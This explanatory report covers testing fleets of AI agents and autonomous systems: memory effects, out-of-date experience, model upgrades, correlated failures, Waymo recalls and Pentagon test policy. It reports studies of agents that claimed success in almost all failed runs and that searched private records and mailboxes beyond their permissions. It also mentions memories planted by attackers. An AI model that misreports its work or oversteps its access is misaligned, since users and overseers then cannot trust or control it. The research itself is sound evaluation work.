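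Real tools have settings of this kind too. The researchers had a language model scan 6,062 public tools, and it flagged 608 as susceptible. They then tried to shift the settings of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools in an isolated copy, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a project that held code covered by health-privacy rules went from private to public. If these rates hold across the whole collection, about 840 tools would be susceptible, including roughly 330 unflagged ones, although the estimate for unflagged tools rests on only three cases.

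Neither defence tested was enough. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's rate with biased memories from 50 to 33 percent. Its rate with neutral memories was 7 percent, so the instruction removed only about 40 percent of the excess. A separate model that filtered out irrelevant memories caught every biased one in the 105 scenarios, where private life and work are easy to tell apart. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 percent of the relevant memories and let through 10 percent of the irrelevant ones. For example, a note that a user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is relevant to planning meals because it suggests a vegetarian diet, but a filter can easily miss the connection.

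### Experience that goes out of date

A memory can also be correct and relevant when an agent saves it but become wrong later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents on six models complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail program. They then changed one detail of the program without telling the agents and gave them a similar task. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old name used it again. The calendar accepted the command, ignored the unknown field and saved an event without participants.

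The table gives success rates on the final task. Incomplete documentation might state that priorities run from 1 to 4, for example, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Suppose half of the company's 200 assistants have used a poorly documented calendar before and the other half are new to it. At first, the experienced assistants succeed every time and the new ones succeed 63 percent of the time. After the calendar changes, the experienced assistants succeed only 23 percent of the time, and the fleet's average falls from 81.5 to 43 percent. A tester who checks only new assistants would miss this drop, because their success rate is 63 percent both before and after the change.

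Users may not notice the failures either, because with complete documentation the agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. At most 6 percent of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. Success after a change fell with experience, from 46 percent after one earlier task to 26 percent after ten.

Announcing the update barely helped. An instruction to check the saved result and correct any mistake raised success to 91 percent with complete documentation and 69 percent without it, but required more than twice as many model calls. The programs were small and artificial, and each changed in only one detail, so the experiment does not show how often real changes would have this effect.

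### Two studies of drift that measure something else

Researchers use "drift" for several different things. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses it for a gradual decline in teams of agents over long use. Rath simulated 847 workflows, with agents modelled on GPT-4 and two Claude models, and used the simulation's own parameters to set the standard for correct answers. In the simulation, task success fell from 87.3 to 50.6 percent, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and three combined remedies reduced drift by 81.5 percent. Rath writes that the fall in success validates drift as a critical reliability concern, but a simulation can't establish that agents in real use decline in this way or at this speed.

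*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested real models, but it uses "drift" to mean that an agent exceeds its permissions within a single task. One agent, asked to draft a follow-up email from a contact record, also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Each of the 648 tasks offered a tempting shortcut of this kind, so these rates do not represent everyday use.

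These rates were stable, with a standard deviation below 0.02 between repeated runs for every model. But the tests repeated the same tasks and did not vary what the agents had accumulated beforehand, so they could not show whether agents in a fleet would behave alike after different histories.

The small standard deviation doesn't show that a model behaves consistently on any one task. A model that decided by coin flip whether to overstep on each task would also have a standard deviation of about 0.02, because each run averages 648 tasks.

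Results vary more in experiments that change the agents' history. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) measures the effects of task order and the model's random sampling separately, for agents that learn through memory on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Changing the task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and random sampling produced 1.1. If the two are independent, task order accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance, and a tester who always used the same order would miss that share.

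*Speculate with Memory* (2026) tests a system that predicts what an agent will observe next. Across three task orders, its accuracy varied by at most 1.6 points without memory and by up to 4.4 points with memory. In *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), researchers shuffled the training tasks, froze the resulting memories and ran the same programming test with each one. The scores depended on the training order, but less when a controller screened each update before the agent saved it.

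### The same test after different histories

In those experiments the agents were given the same tasks in different orders, whereas assistants in real use do different tasks. Few experiments give identical agents different histories and then the same test. In *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked 15 public benchmarks and found none that applied one fixed change to agents with different stored histories and measured how its effects spread, for example from a changed tool to a saved skill.

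The closest experiment is *PATH-Bench*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They call performance path-dependent if an agent's expected score on a fixed probe task varies with the content and order of the agent's history. They combined one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with eight memory systems. They first gave models one task as an example before another, to find out which tasks help or harm performance on others.

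In a matched experiment on programming tasks, each agent did the probe, then five other tasks, then the probe again. The agents stored nothing from the probe. After five helpful tasks, the probe score rose for all eight agents. After five harmful ones, it rose for four agents and fell for the other four, and the largest fall was 14.7 points. The agents then did another five tasks, which often affected the score more than the first five had.

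After longer sequences in which 70 percent of the tasks were harmful, every agent's probe score was between 0.8 and 14.3 points lower than after a short helpful warm-up. The researchers chose tasks for their known effects, so agents with ordinary histories would probably differ less.

Two experiments measured personality instead of task success. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and then fill in an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted about 0.18 rating points more per trait than those of copies that had read the same briefs but had not talked.

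Copies that instead wrote private reflections, using the same number of model calls, showed about three quarters of this effect, and the remaining quarter could be due to chance. So an agent's own accumulated text may be enough to change its answers. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave an ordinary simulated agent the memories of an authoritarian one, and its personality scores moved part of the way towards those of the authoritarian agent. However, questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with a tool.

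Agents with different histories don't always differ measurably. Cochinescu (2026), in *Entropy in Conversational AI*, gave identical agents different histories and found a separation in writing style of 0.003, with a 95 percent interval from −0.011 to 0.019. The model was very small, and its input contained no text from earlier turns. An agent's history could affect its answers only through 12 numbers for style and topic and a rule for choosing among candidate replies. This fits the four-step account above, in which a memory matters only as far as it reaches the model's input or the software around it.

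### A new model with an old memory

A company that upgrades its assistants usually keeps their memories. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent behaves the same after such an upgrade. They gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure, then placed the agents in workplace scenarios where someone pressed them to break a rule. The whole study took 5,760 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each model still followed the rules after this pressure.

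| Model | Without description and memories | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |

The models rank in the opposite order in the last column, although only Gemma's improvement is clearly more than chance. A company that compared the bare models would have ranked Gemma last, though it did best with the material the agents would carry.

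Replacing Gemma with GLM lowered compliance by 3.3 points, more than doubling the violation rate from 2.9 to 6.2 percent. Replacing it with DeepSeek lowered compliance by 2.5 points, though that result is borderline. Swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference. Every model's stated intention in every run was strong compliance, so asking the agents about their intentions would not have revealed these differences.

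The memories in that study were short and invented. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) instead had two small models, Llama and Qwen, write their own notes on 48 artificial histories and then answer questions from them. Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 points when it used Qwen's notes, and Qwen's fell by 13.3 points when it used Llama's. The average change is close to zero, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss both effects. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 86 percent of the facts needed and Llama's only 65 percent.

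When the models instead filled in records with a fixed format, swapping models changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 points. The researchers had designed the format around the facts in the histories, so real memories may not fit a fixed format as neatly. They advise developers to test the new model on the old memories and, where privacy rules allow, to keep the original history. Rewriting poor notes without that history never restored 90 percent of the new model's normal performance.

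### Testing agents with their memories

One way to test a fleet of agents is to treat each memory as a unit and spread the runs over a random sample of memories, as with the drones. The sample should include memories from both light users and what Qian and colleagues call power users, whose assistants have many saved skills that a changed tool could break.

Tests should use agents' real memories. Xu and colleagues also gave agents an invented history in which the earlier agent had checked its result. The agents copied the check and succeeded 88 percent of the time after a silent change, compared with 46 percent when the history came from their own experience. A test with this invented history would have found only about a fifth of the harm. Real memories contain private information, however, so a company may have to run the tests inside each user's account and collect only the scores.

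A tester can find out whether a particular memory causes a problem by running the same task with and without it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's state just before an action and continues from it twice, once with the agent's memories intact and once with one of them neutralised. The tools, surroundings and random seed stay the same. The method is meant to detect memories planted by attackers, but the comparison works for ordinary ones too.

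Suppose the employee's assistant chooses "quick" in 8 of 20 runs with the note and 1 of 20 without it. Chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 50 comparisons, so the note is probably responsible. Testing every memory separately takes one extra run per memory for each repetition. It can also miss the cause when two notes record the same preference, because removing only one may change nothing. The tester should therefore also try removing both together.

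The company can also give all its assistants the same probe tasks every month. It should run the probes on a copy of each assistant, so that they leave nothing in the original's memory, and score what the copy does rather than what it says it will do. Passing 20 representative probes rules out only failure rates above about 14 percent for that assistant, so probes are better at finding assistants that differ greatly from the rest than at certifying any one of them. Some probes should use tools that have recently changed, because an assistant that passed last month may still be following the old instructions.

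## When similar units fail together

The company's 200 assistants have different memories but share one model, just as a fleet of drones can share one vision system. The more alike the units are, the more a test of one reveals about the others, but any fault the test misses is likely to be in all of them.

In a *common-cause failure*, several units fail at once for the same reason, such as a flaw in a model, a bank of fog or the faulty map update that grounded the delivery drones. This differs from a high failure rate, because drones with worn rotors may fail often but on different days.

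### One hundred units and one expected failure

Suppose a coastguard sends out 100 drones together on each search, and each drone has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given search. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k drones fail is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones from 100. If the drones are instead perfect copies and all meet the same condition, either they all succeed or they all fail.

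| | Independent failures | Perfect copies, same condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per search | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

A test that reports only the average failure rate can't distinguish these fleets. Flying one drone 10,000 times wouldn't help, because it would fail about 100 times in either case.

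Most real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, the variance of the number that fail among N drones is

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 100 drones and p = 1%, the variance of the number of failures is 0.99 when ρ is 0 and 99 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 5.9, about six times the variance of the independent fleet, because the correlation adds to the variance for each of the 4,950 pairs of drones.

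Shared weather alone can produce such a correlation. The harbour drones fly 60 percent of their missions in clear air, where they fail 1 percent of the time, and 40 percent in fog, where they fail 15 percent of the time. Even if the drones fail independently of one another in any given weather, two flying at the same time will both fail on 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.91 percent of missions. Squaring their overall failure rate of 6.6 percent gives 0.44 percent, less than half the true figure.

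In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warned the Pentagon to expect autonomous machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force. They inferred this from how the machines are made and did not measure it. They also think there are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory and missions for anyone to test even a representative sample, so a shared fault could easily go undetected in testing.

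### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One way to avoid shared faults is *N-version programming*, which *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and a computer runs all of them on each input and takes the majority's answer. The idea came from hardware, where parts wear out independently. But as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, design faults in software don't necessarily cause independent failures.

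Knight and Leveson published the classic test of independence in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities, working separately, each write a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

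Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when less than one was expected. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. In the researchers' view, the students had misunderstood the same pieces of mathematics, and the specification was not to blame. The shared faults examined in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities,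 so having the same teachers does not explain them.

The published counts also show how much a vote would have helped. If an engineer picked three of the 27 programs at random, and the trio failed whenever at least two of them did, it would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for an average single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. So the experiment is equally good evidence that diversity helps and that it helps less than a calculation assuming independence suggests. Knight and Leveson say that their result doesn't mean the method never works, and that it may not extend to other applications. Their programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

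### Language models that make the same mistakes

Separately trained language models resemble the students' programs in this respect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

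Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Choosing models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

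Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error, and this happens most often with accurate models. The models are also old, but newer work finds the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If 15 models made independent errors and were each right 75 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

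Agreement on a wrong answer is what defeats a vote. For a fleet, it is often enough that two units fail on the same mission, in whatever way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of joint failure as

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. They apply it to pairs of models that judge whether claims are true, counting a joint failure when both accept the same false claim. The study used 15 models from five families, and one of its methods read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With that method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint failures fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a slightly different way of reading the activity, the correlation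 fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while joint failures rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The correlation accounts for only about half of the joint failures, and the models' own error rates account for the rest.

Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, gives only about as much information as two independent judges. By the usual formula, nine judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8ρ) independent ones, which equals two when ρ is about 0.44.

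### A recall of 3,871 driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis share software. On June 8, 2026, the company's safety board decided to recall 3,871 of them because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. According to the filing, 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect, though this does not mean that every car drove into a construction zone.

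The incidents came in clusters. On April 19, five cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Such clusters are to be expected when cars with identical software reach the same roadworks, but nobody can calculate a correlation without a count of the cars that passed safely.

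Uniformity also made the repair quick. Waymo began sending out corrected software on June 16, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by June 29. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. The last three came days after another software update meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars and stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a lasting remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents.

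An update can also introduce a shared fault. An earlier Waymo recall concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. It covered software from the August 20, 2025 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Any car tested before August 20 would have been running different software.

### Whether to mix versions in a fleet

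The case for deliberate diversity is that if half of Waymo's cars had run a separately built driving system that handled closed lanes correctly, the company could have kept those cars on the freeways. The table applies this reasoning to the coastguard's 100 drones, assuming that each version has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given search, all drones of a version fail together, and the versions fail independently.

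| Fleet | Average failures | Chance of losing 10 or more | Chance of losing 50 or more | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two versions, 50 drones each | 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Ten versions, 10 drones each | 1 | 9.6% | 0.000002% | practically zero |

Diversity replaces rare total losses with more frequent partial ones, without reducing the average number of failures, so its value depends on how many drones a search needs. If a search needs 60, two versions are worse than one, because the loss of either leaves only 50 drones, and the chance of a failed search rises from 1 to 2 percent. Three versions of about 33 drones each would lower that chance to 0.03 percent. A delivery company that pays the same amount for every lost parcel gains nothing on average from any of these mixtures.

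Using several versions also requires more testing. After 3,000 representative flights with no failures, a company can conclude that one version's failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. If it divides those flights equally among three versions, again with no failures, it can conclude only that each version's rate is below about 0.3 percent. Service records are also split among the versions, and each version needs its own set of repairs.

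The extra versions may also be less reliable, which can cancel most of the benefit of a lower correlation. Suppose two systems each fail on 10 percent of missions, and their failures have a correlation of 0.4. The formula for joint failure shows that both fail on 4.6 percent of missions. Replacing one of them with a system that fails on 20 percent of missions, but with a correlation of 0.2, lowers this only to 4.4 percent.

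The most serious objection is that versions built separately may still fail together, as the students' programs and the language models did. Two vision systems from different companies may have learned from similar photographs, and both will perform poorly in fog. *Reliability via N-version programming?* notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing many versions, and that people have begun to experiment with the method again. The lower cost doesn't remove the problem, because if one model writes every version, they may all share its misunderstandings.

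Knight and Leveson suggest a better approach than leaving diversity to chance, which is to look for ways that parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, as hardware designers do. In the harbour, the shared cause of failure is fog, so the operator might pair a camera drone with one that uses radar. Suppose the radar drone fails on 6 percent of flights in clear air, where small boats confuse it, but on only 1 percent in fog. Both drones then fail on 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.096% of missions. This is about a ninth of the rate for two camera drones. It is also well below the 0.26 percent expected if the two drones failed independently, because the radar drone is most reliable in fog, when the camera drone fails most often.

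Two versions of a program can be useful even without a third to break a tie. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signal control, and the signals turned red if the results differed. This works where stopping is safe, but it gives no protection when both programs make the same mistake.

### Counting joint failures

Separate failure rates don't show how much failures overlap, so a tester has to run the units or versions on the same inputs and record which ones fail on each. In 1,000 missions flown side by side, two camera drones would each fail about 66 times. They would fail on the same mission about 9 times, compared with about 4 if their failures were independent. A camera drone and a radar drone would fail on the same mission about once. Such small counts vary a lot by chance, so the tester needs several thousand joint missions to measure the difference well.

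Counting shared faults in the code is a poor substitute for counting joint failures. Four of the 27 students made the mistake with cosines, which caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more of those programs fail on the same input only eight times. The faults that matter most to a fleet are those that make several units fail on the same mission.

The units should also run at the same time and use the same maps, servers and networks as they will in service. Testing drones one after another will never show what happens when 100 of them call an overloaded server at once.

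If nobody has the correct answers, disagreement between siblings can reveal some errors, but not those they share. To detect some shared errors in models that judge claims, Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for how often the models fail together. The true rate can be much higher, because the method misses pairs where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

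Showing that very reliable systems fail independently would take too many joint tests to be practical. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 missions and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million missions. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take 300 million joint missions without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak. A company that has flown 3,000 joint missions without a joint failure can claim only that the joint failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, even if the product of the two separate rates is much smaller.

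## Testing before, during and after fielding

The 200 delivery drones make 180,000 deliveries every ninety days, more flights than any company could afford to run as tests. If none of them failed, the 3/n rule would put the fleet's failure rate below about 0.002 percent, compared with a limit of 0.6 percent from the original 500 flights. The lower figure would hold only if the deliveries were independent and the drones, their software and their missions stayed much the same throughout. Testing throughout a system's life can therefore support much stronger claims than a single test, provided somebody keeps checking for changes that make the older results irrelevant.

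### The Pentagon's manual on testing AI

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, in force since December 9, 2024, requires testing of AI-enabled and autonomous military systems to keep pace with the model's development and to continue once the system is in service. It also distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Who has it | Where the examples come from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
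| Training | Developers | Real or artificial data | Teach the model |
| Validation | Developers | Same population as the training data | Check learning and adjust the training settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Possibly the same population again | Assess the finished model |
| Independent test | Testers only | Realistic scenarios, with familiar and unfamiliar cases | Evaluate performance in operations |

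None of the independent examples may appear in the other three sets. This separation matters because the manual allows developers to repeat training until a model reaches the required performance. Suppose a contract requires 95 percent accuracy, every training run produces a model that is right 93 percent of the time, and each model gets a fresh test of 400 cases. Each model has about a 7 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer trains ten, the chance that at least one passes is about 50 percent. A model that passed by luck would fail a second test of the same size, on cases the developer has never seen, about 93 percent of the time.

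The independent set has to represent operations but also include unfamiliar examples. Testers who add many of these have to reweight their results before treating the overall score as a forecast.

The manual warns that repeated training on the same inputs can yield different models, so a test result applies to one trained model, not to every model trained the same way. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware. If the drone company shrinks its vision model to fit a cheaper computer in half the fleet, those drones no longer carry the model that passed the test, even if the release has the same name.

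Before a system enters service, its programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger new tests. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or surroundings. Test organisations must help to promptly detect *data drift*, a change over time in the inputs the system receives. They must also support safeguards for when the system performs poorly, such as automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

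For systems that learn, test plans must state when, how and how often training happens, including during the test. Testers must also study unexpected behaviour that emerges as the system adapts to its inputs.

The manual sets no rule for how many units to test or how to pick them, and no general limit on acceptable drift. It also excludes generative AI, including language-model agents, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It was to be extended to cover these once test methods for them had matured. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the department's newer name), still showed the manual with its original date and no recorded changes.

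### Advice for systems that change in service

Two guidebooks from 2025 give advice on developmental testing. In the February guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because small changes in the input can change a model's output and developers often change the system's configuration quickly. It recommends treating testing as a continuum that includes continuous validation of learning systems, and leaves generative AI to a later edition.

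The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and other factors can combine into billions or trillions of situations. At a million simulated tests a day, testing a trillion situations would take more than 2,700 years. Many serious failures are also too rare to appear before fielding. The guidebook therefore recommends testing systems after acceptance through continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and "red teams" who try to make them fail.

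A system's missions can change even if the system doesn't. The GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was meant for fixed targets such as buildings, but its users later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous weapon might have to manage such a change without continuous human control, so testers would need to evaluate the new use before anyone relied on it.

For systems that learn in service, the guidebook calls test results "only a snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would have to find out whether it also avoids brown ground that it could safely cross. Monitoring everyday missions won't reveal that a system can no longer handle a rare but important situation, so testers need to keep testing it in that situation.

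The guidebook also suggests plotting failures over time to estimate when a system will be good enough. It warns that most models used for this don't account for changes in the environment. If the delivery drones fail less and less from March to July, for example, the reason may be drier weather rather than better software.

The National Academies committee holds that deployed models will certainly meet unfamiliar conditions. If so, some of the evidence about how they behave can come only from the field, which is another reason to test them in service. The Air Force's traditional sequence of tests ends before that evidence is available.

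### Cuts at the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress established in 1983, independently oversees the testing of major US weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to reduce its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

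The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined the effects. Tables in its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 positions, 106 of them filled.

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Manual 5000.101 also covers systems that aren't on the list, but DOT&E has to review and approve test documents only for those that are.

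The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. This is a particular problem for testing over a system's life, which depends on comparing new results with old ones.

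In a separate review, GAO recommended involving testers in acquisition strategies, testing in repeated rounds and seeking users' views throughout. The department agreed fully with seven of the review's 13 recommendations and partly with five. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* also calls for a test workforce, facilities and procedures that can keep pace with AI and autonomy, but the loss of half the staff will make that harder.

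The public can also see less of the test results. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), DOT&E removed its public reports from its website and now requires a department-issued card for access. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, but the reports let outsiders check whether the military has fixed known faults. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) found that the annual reports were still reachable on August 17, 2026, although the links to them were gone, and posted its own copies.

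### Approving one use and context at a time

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that regulators approve a system for specific uses in specific contexts, rather than make a single yes-or-no decision about the whole system, and revise the approvals as evidence comes in. A drone might be approved to deliver parcels in suburbs but not in a city centre. The paper compares this with the way the FDA first allows a drug for limited uses under close supervision and widens its approval later.

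Their proposal has three stages of testing:

1. *Early-phase testing* takes place in a laboratory or on a computer model. Designers describe the system's parts, the contexts it should work in, what counts as success in each, and the variations it should withstand.
2. *Transitional testing* takes place in realistic or real surroundings under close control. Testers deliberately look for contexts in which the system fails.
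3. *Confirmatory testing* takes place in the approved contexts, with monitoring but no extra restrictions. Testers measure reliability and check whether the system's idea of success matches its users'.

A discovery at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one. Transitional testing resembles debug testing, so its failure count poorly predicts the failure rate in service. Confirmatory testing can predict that rate, but only for the approved pairs.

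Their example has a delivery drone and a delivery robot on the ground, which share an area divided into a grid. The robot moves at random. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection, which it loses with probability p₁. It then lands where it is and stays there until it reconnects, with probability p₂. If it lands on the robot's square, that counts as a crash. The drone must satisfy the logical formula

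¬Crash U Goal

which means "no crash until the goal". A program called Storm finds the flight strategy with the best chance of achieving this.

The designers know little about the connection at first, so they assume the probabilities p₁ and p₂ are equal. The calculation then gives a success rate of at least about 93 percent. If later tests show the probabilities differ, the designers return to the model and calculate the success rate for different combinations of p₁ and p₂. They might approve only areas where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, but a city might not, because concrete buildings weaken the signal.

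The company could fit a better radio, put up more signal towers, or let the drone land on rooftops, where the robot never goes. In the model, a drone that can land on rooftops succeeds whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, but it may have to wait a long time for the robot to leave the delivery point. The designers would therefore have to add battery charge to the model.

These figures come from a simplified model, not from flights, and a success rate of 93 percent would still allow 140 failures among 2,000 deliveries a day. But the approval depends on p₁, which testers can easily measure in a new district. If a drone lost its connection in 8 of 100 independent checks there, the 95 percent upper bound on p₁ would be about 14 percent, just inside the limit. The testers wouldn't need to fly any complete deliveries, but they would be relying on the model's other assumptions. For example, if robots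 tend to gather where drones land, the real risk will be higher than the model predicts.

The approval also needs to cover differences between drones. A drone with a damaged antenna will lose its connection more often than the one the testers used, so the company should approve combinations of configuration, use and context.

The September guidebook recommends a similar approach called *task-based certification*. An autonomous system would earn approval for one task at a time, much as human operators gain qualifications during training.

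### A test plan for 200 drones

The delivery company can combine these ideas in one plan, starting with a record of each drone's model file, software version, hardware revisions, calibration and repairs. A program can check most of this remotely every day. For AI assistants, the record would also include a protected copy of each one's memory. Without such records, the company can't tell which drones an old test result still applies to, or which ones share a newly discovered fault.

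It then chooses a fixed set of reference tests and runs them on a random sample of drones every three months. Delivery records will soon show if a drone is dropping a fifth of its parcels, but not if it has stopped detecting thin cables, because it may not come near a cable for months. The reference tests should therefore include rare hazards. The drones have to fly these tests, because feeding recorded images into their computers would test the software but not the cameras.

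The size of the sample depends on how widespread a problem the company wants to find. Suppose 5 percent of the units in a large fleet have diverged from the rest. Each randomly chosen unit has a 95 percent chance of being normal, so the chance that a sample of n units includes at least one diverged unit is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5 percent of a large fleet have diverged, the chance that a random sample of n units includes at least one of them reaches 95 percent when n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the company needs to test 59 units. If all 59 are normal, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the fleet have diverged. In a fleet of 200 drones of which ten have diverged, 51 are enough, because each normal drone drawn raises the share of diverged drones among the rest.

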